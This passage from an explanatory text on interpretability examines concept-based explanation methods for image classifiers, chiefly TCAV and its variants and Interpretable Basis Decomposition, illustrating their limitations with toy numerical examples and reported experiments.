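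Kim and colleagues applied relative TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used ImageNet classifiers. "Striped" was the most important of the textures for "zebra" in every layer where the directions passed the significance test. "Red" mattered for "fire engine", "Siberian husky" for "dogsled", and "arms" for "dumbbell". An earlier visualisation of a dumbbell unit had shown an arm attached to the dumbbell, and TCAV quantified the association. The researchers also found that the class "apron" was sensitive to "female" and the class "ping-pong ball" to a race concept.

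The zebra and fire engine results support the method only weakly, because anyone would have predicted them and a method that only detected which things appear together in photographs would produce them too. The apron result is more useful because it suggests a bias to investigate. It does not establish that the network uses gender itself, since a concept correlated with the one the network uses can also score highly.

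### Why a linear head makes the score all or nothing

In the toy network, the "bedroom" logit is a weighted sum of the last activation with weights (3, 2, 1). The gradient is therefore (3, 2, 1) for every image, and the sensitivities are:

- bed: 3·1 + 2·0 + 1·0 = 3.0
- lamp: 3·0.6 + 2·0.8 + 1·0 = 3.4

Every picture of a bedroom gives these two sensitivities, and so does a picture of an empty field. Both are positive, so both TCAV scores are 1. A direction with a sensitivity of 0.01 would also score 1, and one with −0.01 would score 0.

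Aslam and colleagues prove in general that if the part of the network after the chosen layer computes a class logit as w · a plus a constant, the sensitivity is w · v for every input. The TCAV score is then 1 when w · v is positive and 0 otherwise, and the pictures of the class don't affect it. ResNet, Inception and DenseNet all end in a pooling layer followed by a linear layer, so this applies to all three at the pooling layer. Aslam and colleagues trained them to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities and tested the class "non-blond" for the concept "necktie", which blond people in the dataset rarely wear. At the pooling layer, all three networks had an average score of 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000.

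This result shows only that w · v had the same sign in every run, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. An average score of 0.7 at such a layer would mean that the sign was positive in 70% of the retrainings, although a reader would normally take it to mean that the concept mattered for 70% of the pictures. This complicates the choice of layer, because Kim and colleagues note that layers close to the logit influence the prediction more directly, yet the score is least informative in the layer closest to it.

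Aslam and colleagues use the result to save time by replacing the backward passes over all class pictures with the single product w · v. They also propose the last layer as a stand-in for the few layers before it. To test this, they measure the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. With a concept direction based on the difference between group means, agreement was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers back, though it was only 0.20 for one DenseNet layer. If the last-layer score is 0 or 1, agreement above 0.75 means that the earlier scores differ from that value by less than 0.25 on average. The share of pictures may therefore carry little information in those layers too.

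Relative TCAV can separate the two toy concepts, but it exaggerates the difference. If the direction for "bed" against "lamp" is the difference between their two directions, (0.4, −0.8, 0), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. So "bed" scores 0 and "lamp" scores 1, although the class is strongly and almost equally sensitive to both. A concept with a low relative score has less effect than its rival, but its effect may still be large.

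### Why sensitivity is not a share of the prediction

Sensitivity is a slope that gives the change in the logit per unit of movement along a direction, whatever the picture contains. The 3.4 for "lamp" in the toy example is therefore not the part of the photograph's "bedroom" logit of 12 that is due to the lamp. A photograph with the activation (0, 0, 4) has nothing along either concept direction and a logit of 4, but its sensitivity to "lamp" is still 3.4.

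Calculating a concept's contribution requires both the slope and the amount of the concept in the picture. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats concept importance as input attribution, with concepts in place of pixels. For the last layer before the logits, it lists gradient times input, which multiplies the slope by the amount, among the optimal methods.

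Even this doesn't give each concept's share of the logit if the directions overlap. Taking the dot product of the activation (2, 1, 4) with each direction gives 2 units of "bed" and 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2 units of "lamp". Multiplying by the slopes gives 6.0 for "bed" and 6.8 for "lamp", a total of 12.8. The whole logit is only 12, and 4 of that comes from unit 3, which belongs to neither concept. The total is too high because "lamp" includes a good deal of unit 1, which is already counted in full under "bed", so a true decomposition has to divide the overlap between them.

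TCAV also measures sensitivity for only one class at a time. If moving towards "striped" raises the logits of "zebra" and "tiger" equally, both classes can have a TCAV score of 1, although the movement does not help the network choose between them. The score also does not show where in a picture the concept is. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) notes that this makes it hard to judge whether a high score comes from the intended concept. It combines a map of the concept's location with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. This gives an attribution to the concept in a particular picture.

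### The captioned images

Testing an explanation method requires knowing, at least roughly, what a network bases its predictions on. Kim and colleagues built a dataset with three classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, and wrote a caption into each picture. In the noise-free version, the caption always named the class. In other versions, each caption had a fixed chance, for instance 30%, of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks at different noise levels, and each could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both.

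Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions served as an approximate ground truth. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture, and if it dropped sharply, the network must have depended on the caption. For TCAV, the image concept came from the pictures of each class, and the caption concept came from captions whose surrounding pixels had been shuffled.

All four networks still recognised cabs without captions, and TCAV scored the image concept higher than the caption concept in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions increased with the noise level, as expected if noisy captions force a network to rely on the picture, and the TCAV score for the image concept increased too. This is evidence of faithfulness because it compares the scores with the network's behaviour rather than with a person's sense of what is plausible. But the test is small and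 easy. The researchers report the match for two classes, judge it from plotted curves, and use two very different concepts, the image and its printed caption.

They then showed heatmaps from two of the networks, those with 0% and 100% noise, to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person did six tasks for one network, covering three classes and two heatmap methods. In each task, they saw four pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the model, on ten-point scales. This test produced the near-chance result of 52% correct answers mentioned earlier. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference or rated the wrong concept higher. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one heatmap method conveyed the correct answer, the other did not.

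These results are good evidence that people can't reliably judge the importance of a concept by looking at a few heatmaps. They are weaker evidence that TCAV is better, because the comparison was uneven. TCAV received the two candidate concepts in advance and returned one number for each, whereas participants had to estimate these numbers by eye. A closer comparison would have used the total heatmap values inside and outside the caption. The researchers also didn't test how well people interpret TCAV scores.

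*Cause and Effect* (2021) reports an experiment with captioned images in which the directional derivatives had the wrong sign. The training set consisted of dogs captioned "dog" and cats captioned "cat", so the caption "cat" never appeared on a dog. The test pictures covered all four combinations of animal and caption. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet, moving the activations towards the concept "caption cat" should have lowered the score for the class "dog", but the directional derivative was positive for every test picture. The paper's own method, which compares the outputs of a concept classifier and the class classifier over many pictures, recovered the intended relationship.

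One possible explanation is that the direction represented the presence of a caption rather than the word "cat". *Cause and Effect* also set a harder test than the original, because it used a concept that should have counted against the class, whereas Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of evidence that could both support it. The two experiments are compatible if TCAV is better at detecting that a network uses something than at determining what it represents to the network.

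### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). Doctors determine the grade from specific signs, which served as the concepts.

For grade 4, the scores largely agreed with medical practice. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists the relevant concepts as scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina or into the vitreous, and new vessels with fibrous growth, all of which had high scores. Venous beading, included as a non-diagnostic sign, had a low score.

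For grade 1, the model departed from the doctors' rules. Microaneurysms, which are typical of this grade, had a high score, but so did HMA, a category of aneurysms that indicates a higher grade and is more common at grade 2. The model also often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). Kim and colleagues regard the two findings as consistent, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

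The case shows that TCAV can turn a general complaint, that the model confuses two grades, into a specific suspicion that a doctor can discuss. However, the score doesn't explain the error. A positive sensitivity means that HMA raises the logit for grade 1. On its own, this would push pictures with HMA towards grade 1, but the reported mistakes go towards grade 2. HMA could still be responsible if it raised the grade 2 logit even more, but checking this requires comparing the sizes of the two sensitivities, and the TCAV score keeps only their signs. The researchers also did not test whether reducing the model's response to HMA would correct the mistakes.

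### What the sign count discards, and α-TCAV

Counting signs makes the score easy to read because it keeps the score between 0 and 1 and makes it comparable across layers whose gradients differ in scale. But ten pictures with sensitivities of 0.01 then count as much as ten with sensitivities of 5. A class whose sensitivity to a concept is exactly zero for every picture also gets the same score of 0 as one whose sensitivity is strongly negative for every picture. Kim and colleagues mention using the magnitudes instead as an option, and *CEBaB* (2022), which estimates how concepts affect language models, uses the directional derivative itself.

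The sign count also makes the score unstable for concepts with little influence. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of the concept direction falls roughly as 1/N with the number N of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, because a tiny change in the direction can flip the sign for pictures whose sensitivity is close to zero. The paper therefore recommends dividing the random examples into several modest batches, computing a direction and a score from each, and averaging the scores.

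In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute this advice. They use all the examples for a single direction and replace the count with a graded vote. Each picture's vote is Φ(α·S(x)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. α sets the steepness. As α approaches zero, every vote approaches 0.5, and as α grows without limit, the votes become the 0s and 1s of ordinary TCAV.

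To choose α, Schnoor and colleagues estimate how uncertain each sensitivity is. The standard error of the sensitivity is τ = √(zᵀΣz), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimated concept direction and z is the gradient for a picture. They use Φ(κ·S/τ) as the vote, with the same steepness κ for all pictures. With κ = 1, the vote equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about its value. The table compares these votes with ordinary ones for some invented sensitivities.

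| Estimated sensitivity | Standard error | TCAV vote | α-TCAV vote (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 |

A small change in the direction could turn the first row into the second, which would move the ordinary vote from 1 to 0 and the graded vote from 0.69 to 0.31. With a linear head, every picture has the same sensitivity, so the ordinary score must be 0 or 1, but the graded score can take any value in between.

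Schnoor and colleagues object to averaging because smaller batches produce noisier directions, which pull the average towards 0.5. Suppose a concept's true sensitivity is twice the standard error of an estimate from all the examples. The expected TCAV vote is then 0.98 with one direction computed from all the examples, but 0.81 with five directions computed from a fifth of the examples each. For readers who prefer the more cautious average, they derive a second setting, κ = 1/√(s − 1), which gives the same expected score as averaging over s batches. They prove that, under their model, its variance is never larger than that of averaging. For a concept with no effect, the variance is about a third smaller, falling from 0.050 to 0.032 with five batches, for example.

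They tested the method on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 repeated draws of the examples in each setting. The classifier had a non-linear head, so scores could fall between 0 and 1. The batch-matching setting had the lowest variance and stayed close to the averaged scores, as the theory predicts, while ordinary TCAV consistently had the highest variance. However, the ranking of concepts hardly changed, and the rank correlation between each new score and its older counterpart was close to 1. Existing rankings of clearly separated concepts are therefore probably unaffected by this particular problem, and α-TCAV matters mainly for borderline concepts.

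α-TCAV, which Schnoor and colleagues present as taking magnitude into account, does so only relative to the noise when κ = 1. The first and third rows of the table have the same sensitivity, and the vote rises from 0.69 to 0.98 only because the estimate is more precise. With enough examples, any nonzero sensitivity produces a vote near 0 or 1, however little the concept affects the logit. The score measures confidence in the sensitivity's sign, so a user who wants to know how strongly a class responds still has to look at S. The graded vote is also not fully stable for a concept with exactly no effect. Under the normal model, it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its variance is then 1/12 instead of 1/4, and more examples don't reduce this variance.

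In the bird experiment, the way the reference direction was computed caused more disagreement than the choice of vote. Schnoor and colleagues computed this direction for each attribute in two ways. One pooled all pictures with and without the attribute, so it could partly reflect which species have it. The other compared pictures with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the differences. The share of pictures with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. The votes with κ = 1 agreed best with the signs from the pooled direction, while the more cautious setting generally agreed better with those from the species-balanced direction. A probability can therefore be well calibrated for the wrong direction, and the researchers acknowledge that smoothing can't correct for this.

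## Whether an accurate concept classifier has found the concept

Every TCAV score depends on a direction meant to represent a concept. Kim and colleagues take this direction from a linear classifier, and researchers usually judge it by the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures. High accuracy shows that the activations contain something correlated with the concept, but this may not be the concept itself, since a classifier can recognise pictures of cars by their roads. Even a classifier that relies on no such cue can have a weight vector that differs from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

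### Classifiers trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a classifier can do on cues alone. They used 148 object concepts from Broden and a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For "horse", the procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
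3. Train a second classifier to separate these false positives from the 50 original pictures without horses.
4. Test both classifiers on the same 100 pictures with horses and 100 without.

The second classifier's training set contains no pictures labelled "horse". Averaged over the 148 concepts, such classifiers were still 74% accurate, against 81% for ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two directions for a concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. The false positives suggest which cues the classifiers used. Those for "building" often showed sky, and those for "car" showed roads and buildings.

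The accuracy result is strong evidence that an accuracy of 74%, or even 81%, doesn't establish that a classifier has found its concept. But it doesn't show that 24 of an ordinary classifier's 31 points above chance come from spurious cues. Step 2 selects pictures that score high along the ordinary direction, so the second classifier learns part of that direction, including any part that really represents horses. For example, a donkey could easily be a false positive, and a classifier trained on donkeys would recognise horses by their real resemblance to donkeys. The comparison with sinks and toilets does not correct for this selection. Repeating the procedure with randomly labelled pictures would show how much similarity the selection produces by itself.

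Accuracy on the training pictures is even weaker evidence that a classifier has found the concept. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable on those pictures, but a linear classifier can reproduce almost any labelling of them, because a layer has far more coordinates than the 100 training pictures. Schnoor and colleagues point out that held-out accuracy can also mislead if the groups differ in size. With 30 concept pictures and 3,000 random ones, a classifier that always outputs "absent" is 99% accurate.

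### Three measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures of whether a direction matches its concept:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds the researchers have replaced with random pictures that lack the concept.
- The segmentation score divides the classifier's score among locations, as CAM does with a logit, and gives the share of the positive contributions that fall on the object.
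- Augmentation robustness starts from a change that leaves the concept in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If the activation changes by Δ and v is the concept direction with length 1, the robustness is 1 minus the average of |v · Δ|/‖Δ‖.

The table shows results for classifiers and other methods trained on 50 pictures with each concept and 50 without. "Pooled" methods use the same weight for a channel at every position in the picture. "Fitted to masks" means the researchers trained the direction so that its map of contributions matches the object's outline.

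| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pooled classifier | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of class means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Fitted to masks | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Fitted to masks, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary classifier is barely better than guessing, and only 16% of its positive evidence for an object lies on the object. Some of the drop may come from the network rather than the classifier, because pasting an object into an unrelated scene can change how the network represents the object. Even the pooled direction fitted to masks reaches only 61%.

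The other two measures also need care. If evidence were spread evenly over a picture, the segmentation score would equal the object's share of the area, so a score can be low just because the object is small. A random direction in a layer with many thousands of coordinates would have a robustness score very close to 1, so the high robustness values are weak evidence that a direction represents the concept. I would therefore trust these measures to rank methods, but not to confirm that a direction is the right one.

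Pooling improves the ordinary classifier on every measure in the table. Without it, the classifier for "building" relied heavily on the upper left corner of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. But a pooled direction can't distinguish where a concept appears, which can matter to the network. *Explaining Explainability* trained a network on artificial classes such as "striped triangles on the left". Directions learned from stripes on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, while those learned from stripes on the right often had no significant effect.

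A poorly aligned direction can still be useful. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations towards "dog", the scores for ImageNet's dog breeds rose for about 70% of the pictures, while the scores for most other classes rose for about 50%. This held for all the methods they compared, so the directions contained a good deal of the concept as well as its usual surroundings.

### Why the best separating direction can be the wrong one

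Removing every spurious cue would still leave a problem with the geometry. Suppose a layer has two units. Let c be 1 if a picture has stripes and 0 if it doesn't, and let n be its brightness, which is unrelated to stripes. Unit 1 responds to both and unit 2 to brightness only:

x₁ = c + n, x₂ = n.

A linear classifier with weights (1, −1) can recover the stripes exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = c. It uses unit 2 only to cancel the brightness in unit 1. But adding stripes to a picture raises x₁ by 1 and doesn't change x₂, so the concept moves activations along (1, 0).

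Now suppose that the rest of the network computes a class logit equal to x₂, which stripes do not affect. TCAV scales the classifier's direction to length 1, which gives about (0.71, −0.71), so the sensitivity is 0·0.71 + 1·(−0.71) = −0.71. Every picture has this same negative sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 0, and a reader would conclude that stripes consistently lower the logit. The significance test does not prevent this mistake, because the classifier finds nearly the same direction with every new batch of random pictures.

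Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, divide an activation into the signal, which changes with the concept, and distractors, which are unrelated to the concept label. A classifier's weights depend on both, because cancelling distractors improves its accuracy. The researchers prove that correlated noise can pull the weights of two common linear classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), away from the signal.

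They also show that a unit's scale can affect how accurate the direction is. If a unit's values become 1,000 times as large, the concept moves the activation 1,000 times as far along that axis, but unregularised logistic regression divides the unit's weight by 1,000. The predictions stay the same, but the direction becomes less accurate. Rescaling the units before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers often skip it.

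### Estimating the signal direction

Their repair reverses the regression. A classifier predicts the concept label t from the activations, whereas Pahde and colleagues predict each unit's activation from the label. The coefficient for unit k is

hₖ = cov(aₖ, t)/var(t).

In the example, cov(x₁, c) = var(c) and cov(x₂, c) = 0, so the formula gives (1, 0). The sensitivity of the logit x₂ along this direction is 0, which is correct. When the label is either "present" or "absent", the formula reduces to the mean activation of the pictures with the concept minus the mean activation of those without it.

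To test this, Pahde and colleagues used concepts whose true directions they could measure. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single body part. They measured each direction by producing the same picture with and without the concept and subtracting the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the measured direction than the SVM direction was. The SVM separated the two groups better, as expected from the stripes example.

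The choice also affected TCAV scores. Each bird classifier had to use the part that defined the class, so a score near 0.5 would be wrong. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while directions from linear classifiers gave scores closer to 0.5. For ResNet-18, every method succeeded.

In a more practical test, the researchers tried to remove a network's reliance on the timestamps by continuing its training with a penalty on its sensitivity along the timestamp direction. In VGG-16, the timestamp's share of the input attribution was 62% without the penalty, 55% with the SVM direction and 26% with the difference of means. In ResNet-18, the shares were 30%, 29% and 28% respectively, so the reduction depended strongly on the network. The difference of means still raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 54% to 73% on pictures that all had timestamps,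 but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76%.

The table of alignment measures seems to conflict with these results, because the difference of means does worse there than the ordinary classifier. Part of the conflict arises because hard accuracy measures how well a direction detects a concept, a task for which Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend classifiers. But this does not explain why the difference of means also has a lower segmentation score and is less robust to new backgrounds.

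The likely reason is that the concept is correlated with other features of the pictures. Suppose that striped pictures are also brighter by 0.5 on average. The difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the sensitivity of the logit x₂ along it is 0.5/1.58 = 0.32. The classifier still finds (1, −1), with a sensitivity of −0.71. The correct answer is 0, so the two methods err in opposite directions. The difference of means gives the right direction only if pictures with and without the concept are otherwise alike on average. Timestamps and cartoon birds come closer to meeting this condition than photographs of cars, most of which include a road. Comparing pictures within each species, as Schnoor and colleagues did for bird attributes, removes differences between species but leaves any others.

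In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) try to remove the concept's surroundings before computing the means. A segmentation model outlines the concept in each picture, and the classifier under study processes only the outlined region. The direction is the mean activation of these regions minus the mean activation of regions showing other concepts. This should keep roads from affecting the direction for "car", but the direction now depends on which regions the segmentation model labels as cars.

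Elisha and colleagues also propose two checks, but neither settles whether a direction is right. The first is the average cosine similarity between the direction and the activations of regions that show the concept. This leaves out regions without the concept, so a direction for something common to all regions could score well. The second compares the direction with the gradient of an associated class's logit. In the stripes example, the true direction (1, 0) would score 0 for the logit x₂, because that logit doesn't depend on stripes. So a low score can mean that the network doesn't use the concept, even though the direction is correct.

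### Entangled concepts and disagreement between layers

Correlations in the network's own training data cause a related problem. *Explaining Explainability* studied it with Elements, a dataset of artificial images of shapes that vary in colour and texture. The researchers trained one network on data in which every combination was equally likely, one on data in which only triangles could be red, and one on data in which "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second, and they were nearly identical in the third.

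In the second network, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class definition does not mention colour. *Explaining Explainability* argues that the score is misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among its 5,000 test pictures and so probably did not use colour. But every red shape in the data was a triangle, so the network could have used red as extra evidence for triangles without making a mistake. A red striped square would show whether it did, but the data contained none. In either case, the score can't be read as the effect of redness alone.

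The choice of negative examples also matters. For a network that detects melanoma, *Explaining Explainability* trained classifiers for clinical concepts such as streaks and vascular structures. These classifiers were only 50–65% accurate with random pictures as negatives, and 60–75% accurate with pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Classifiers for rulers and dark corners, which have no medical meaning, reached 80–90%. Low accuracy is a useful warning that a direction may be poor, but choosing the concepts with the highest accuracy here would favour the irrelevant ones.

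Directions for one concept in two layers are rarely equivalent, even if both classifiers are accurate. They are equivalent only if a step along the earlier direction shifts the later activation by the same vector for every picture. A ReLU between the layers usually prevents this. If a later unit is well below zero before the ReLU, a small step doesn't change its output, but if it is above zero, the same step does. *Explaining Explainability* proves that exact equivalence requires the layers in between to compute a linear function plus, at most, a function that repeats after exactly one step along the concept direction. An ordinary network is very unlikely to meet this condition.

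The choice of layer can change the conclusion of a test. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested. Tests in the penultimate layer suggested that stripes have a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while tests in earlier layers suggested that these classes are insensitive to stripes. In a network trained on Elements, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next.

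To measure how common this is, the researchers scored each pair of concept and class from 0, when the layers divide evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, when the influence has the same sign in every layer. The average was 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and 0.841 for Elements. However, 14% of the ImageNet pairs and 23% of the Elements pairs scored 0.5 or less, so the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign from the rest. A result from one layer is therefore often representative, but confirming this requires testing other layers.

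### Concepts that no single direction separates

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that training separates classes, not concepts. In their example, tigers and zebras have stripes, and lions and cows don't. If the average activations are (1, 1) for tigers, (0, 0) for zebras, (1, 0) for lions and (0, 1) for cows, no straight line has tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other. A linear classifier can separate one corner of this square from the rest, so it gets at most three of the four classes right. The striped and unstriped groups both have mean (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction.

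Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They train a classifier that uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are, to draw a curved boundary around the concept examples. In the example, the region for "striped" would be two separate patches, one around the tigers and one around the zebras. Their counterpart to the TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region.

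Like a unit's label, this score doesn't involve the later layers, so it can't show whether the network uses the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their scores agree better with human concept annotations. This agreement is unsurprising, because the scores measure how many pictures in a class contain a concept, and it is not evidence that the scores are more faithful to the network's decisions.

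It is also unclear how often the square occurs in practice. In three or more dimensions, a flat boundary can divide four points in any way if they don't all lie in one plane. A layer with thousands of units therefore has more than enough dimensions to make "striped" linearly separable, if the activations of each class are tightly clustered. A curved boundary also doesn't protect against spurious cues, since a more flexible classifier can use roads as easily as a linear one can.

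### Which faults more data cures

Using more random examples reliably reduces the variation that comes from choosing them at random. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed their rule that the variance of the direction falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They tested it with 10 to 300 random examples on models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The difference of means gave the most stable directions for a given amount of computing time. They therefore recommend it, with as many random examples as possible, to anyone who needs the direction itself, for instance to correct a bias.

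However, their analysis keeps the concept pictures fixed. As the number of random pictures grows, the direction converges to a value that still depends on the concept pictures. If every car in those pictures is on a road, the direction may represent cars with roads instead of cars alone. Adding more random pictures also doesn't remove the instability of TCAV's sign count.

More labelled pictures help with spurious cues, but only for some methods. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues varied the training set from 10 to 250 pictures of each kind. The ordinary classifiers and the directions fitted to masks kept improving, but the difference of means did not. If 99 of 100 car pictures include a road, the one exception hardly affects the mean, but it can move a classifier's boundary. A thousand more street scenes would contain few exceptions, so it is better to collect pictures of cars without roads and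 roads without cars. The first classifier's false positives are a convenient source of pictures of roads without cars.

No amount of data will turn (1, −1) into (1, 0), make directions in different layers equivalent, or let a straight line separate opposite corners of a square. More data can make the wrong answer more convincing, because the classifier in the stripes example would still give −0.71, with less and less variation.

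## Interpretable Basis Decomposition: a prediction as a sum of concepts

*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced IBD, a method that expresses a prediction as a sum of concept contributions and a residual. TCAV, by contrast, tests concepts one at a time, and its scores don't add up to a prediction. IBD approximates a class weight vector by a combination of concept directions and keeps the remainder as the residual. Multiplying each part by a picture's activation divides the picture's logit among the concepts and the residual. Each part also has its own heatmap.

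Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that IBD and TCAV both get their concept directions from linear classifiers. IBD therefore has the weaknesses of such classifiers. TCAV works at any layer, but IBD works at the layer just before the logits, where a prediction can be divided exactly.

### Learning 660 concept directions

Zhou and colleagues used 660 of Broden's object and part concepts, on about 30,000 images. A TCAV classifier takes the activation of a whole picture as its input, but an IBD classifier takes the activation at a single location. For "lamp", the procedure is:

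1. Run the pictures through the network and record the activation a(r) at every location r of the last convolutional layer.
2. Shrink the annotated lamp masks to the same grid, so that each location is labelled "lamp" or "not lamp".
3. Train a logistic classifier to predict this label from a(r), with 20 negative examples for every positive one. Over five rounds, search for negatives that the classifier tends to mistake for lamps and train on those.
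4. Subtract the mean from the classifier's weights v and scale the result to length 1: q = (v − v̄)/‖v − v̄‖.

Each concept has its own classifier because one location can belong to several concepts, such as a car and its wheel.

Labelling single locations should make classifiers less likely to recognise cars by the road around them, because a patch of road beside a car is now a negative example. It doesn't remove the problem, since each value in a late layer depends on a large area of the picture. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, also point out that labelling every pixel adds to the cost of annotation, and that explaining classifiers in another domain requires another annotated dataset.

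Zhou and colleagues evaluated the classifiers by average precision, which is 1 if a classifier ranks every true example above every false one. The mean over the concepts (mAP) was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet18 and 0.804 for ResNet50, all trained on the scene dataset Places365. Even with a mean of 0.8, the classifiers for some concepts may perform badly. These scores are for the classifiers trained in step 3. Subtracting the mean in step 4 changes their direction, so the vectors used in the explanation may detect their concepts less well.

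### Choosing concepts for a class

The next step is to write the class weight vector w as

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r,

with a residual r that is as short as possible. Ordinary least squares would solve this, but it would use all 660 concepts and give many of them negative coefficients. Zhou and colleagues consider negated concepts harder to understand than positive ones, so they require every coefficient to be positive, and they look for a small number of concepts.

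Interpretable Basis Decomposition chooses concepts greedily. At each step, the algorithm tries every remaining concept, refits all the coefficients with that concept included, and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest residual. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version that needs less computation. It picks the concept with the largest dot product with the current residual and refits the coefficients only once per step.

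For "bedroom" in the toy network, w = (3, 2, 1), bed = (1, 0, 0) and lamp = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The example leaves out the centring in step 4 to keep the numbers simple.

| Concepts used | Coefficients | Residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 3 | (0, 2, 1) | 2.24 |
| lamp | 3.4 | (0.96, −0.72, 1) | 1.56 |
| lamp and bed | lamp 2.5, bed 1.5 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The method selects lamp first because it leaves a shorter residual than bed does. Adding bed lowers lamp's coefficient from 3.4 to 2.5, because the two directions overlap and bed now accounts for some of the weight on unit 1. The residual then lies entirely along unit 3, where both concept directions have a zero component.

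The coefficients depend on the class and the concept directions but not on any picture, so they can explain the class as a whole. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG16 with a pooling layer, retrained both networks, and then compared coefficients across classes and networks. In ResNet18, several classes shared the concept "cliff", with different coefficients. For "shoe shop", every network's explanation included "shoe", but VGG16's also included "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet's included "glass" and "check-in-desk".

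Such a difference can come from the greedy search as well as from what the networks learned. If the directions for "shoe" and "boot" are similar, whichever the search picks first leaves little for the other to explain, so a small difference in the weights can decide whether "boot" appears. AlexNet's concept classifiers are also the least accurate of the four, so its odder words may be partly due to poor directions.

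### From the class to a picture

To explain a prediction, IBD multiplies both sides of the decomposition by the activation a:

w · a = s₁(q₁ · a) + … + sₙ(qₙ · a) + r · a.

Each term sᵢ(qᵢ · a) is one concept's contribution, and the class's bias is a separate constant. The toy photograph's activation, (2, 1, 4), has a dot product of 2 with both the bed and lamp directions, so bed contributes 1.5·2 = 3, lamp contributes 2.5·2 = 5, and the residual contributes 4. These add up to the logit, 12.

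Because the activation is a sum or average over locations, the same calculation works at each location and gives one heatmap per concept. The photograph's four regions have these values:

| Region | Bed | Lamp | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole image | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |

The last column is the CAM heatmap, so IBD locates the evidence in the same places as CAM and also divides the evidence in each region by concept. In region 1, bed and lamp contribute equally.

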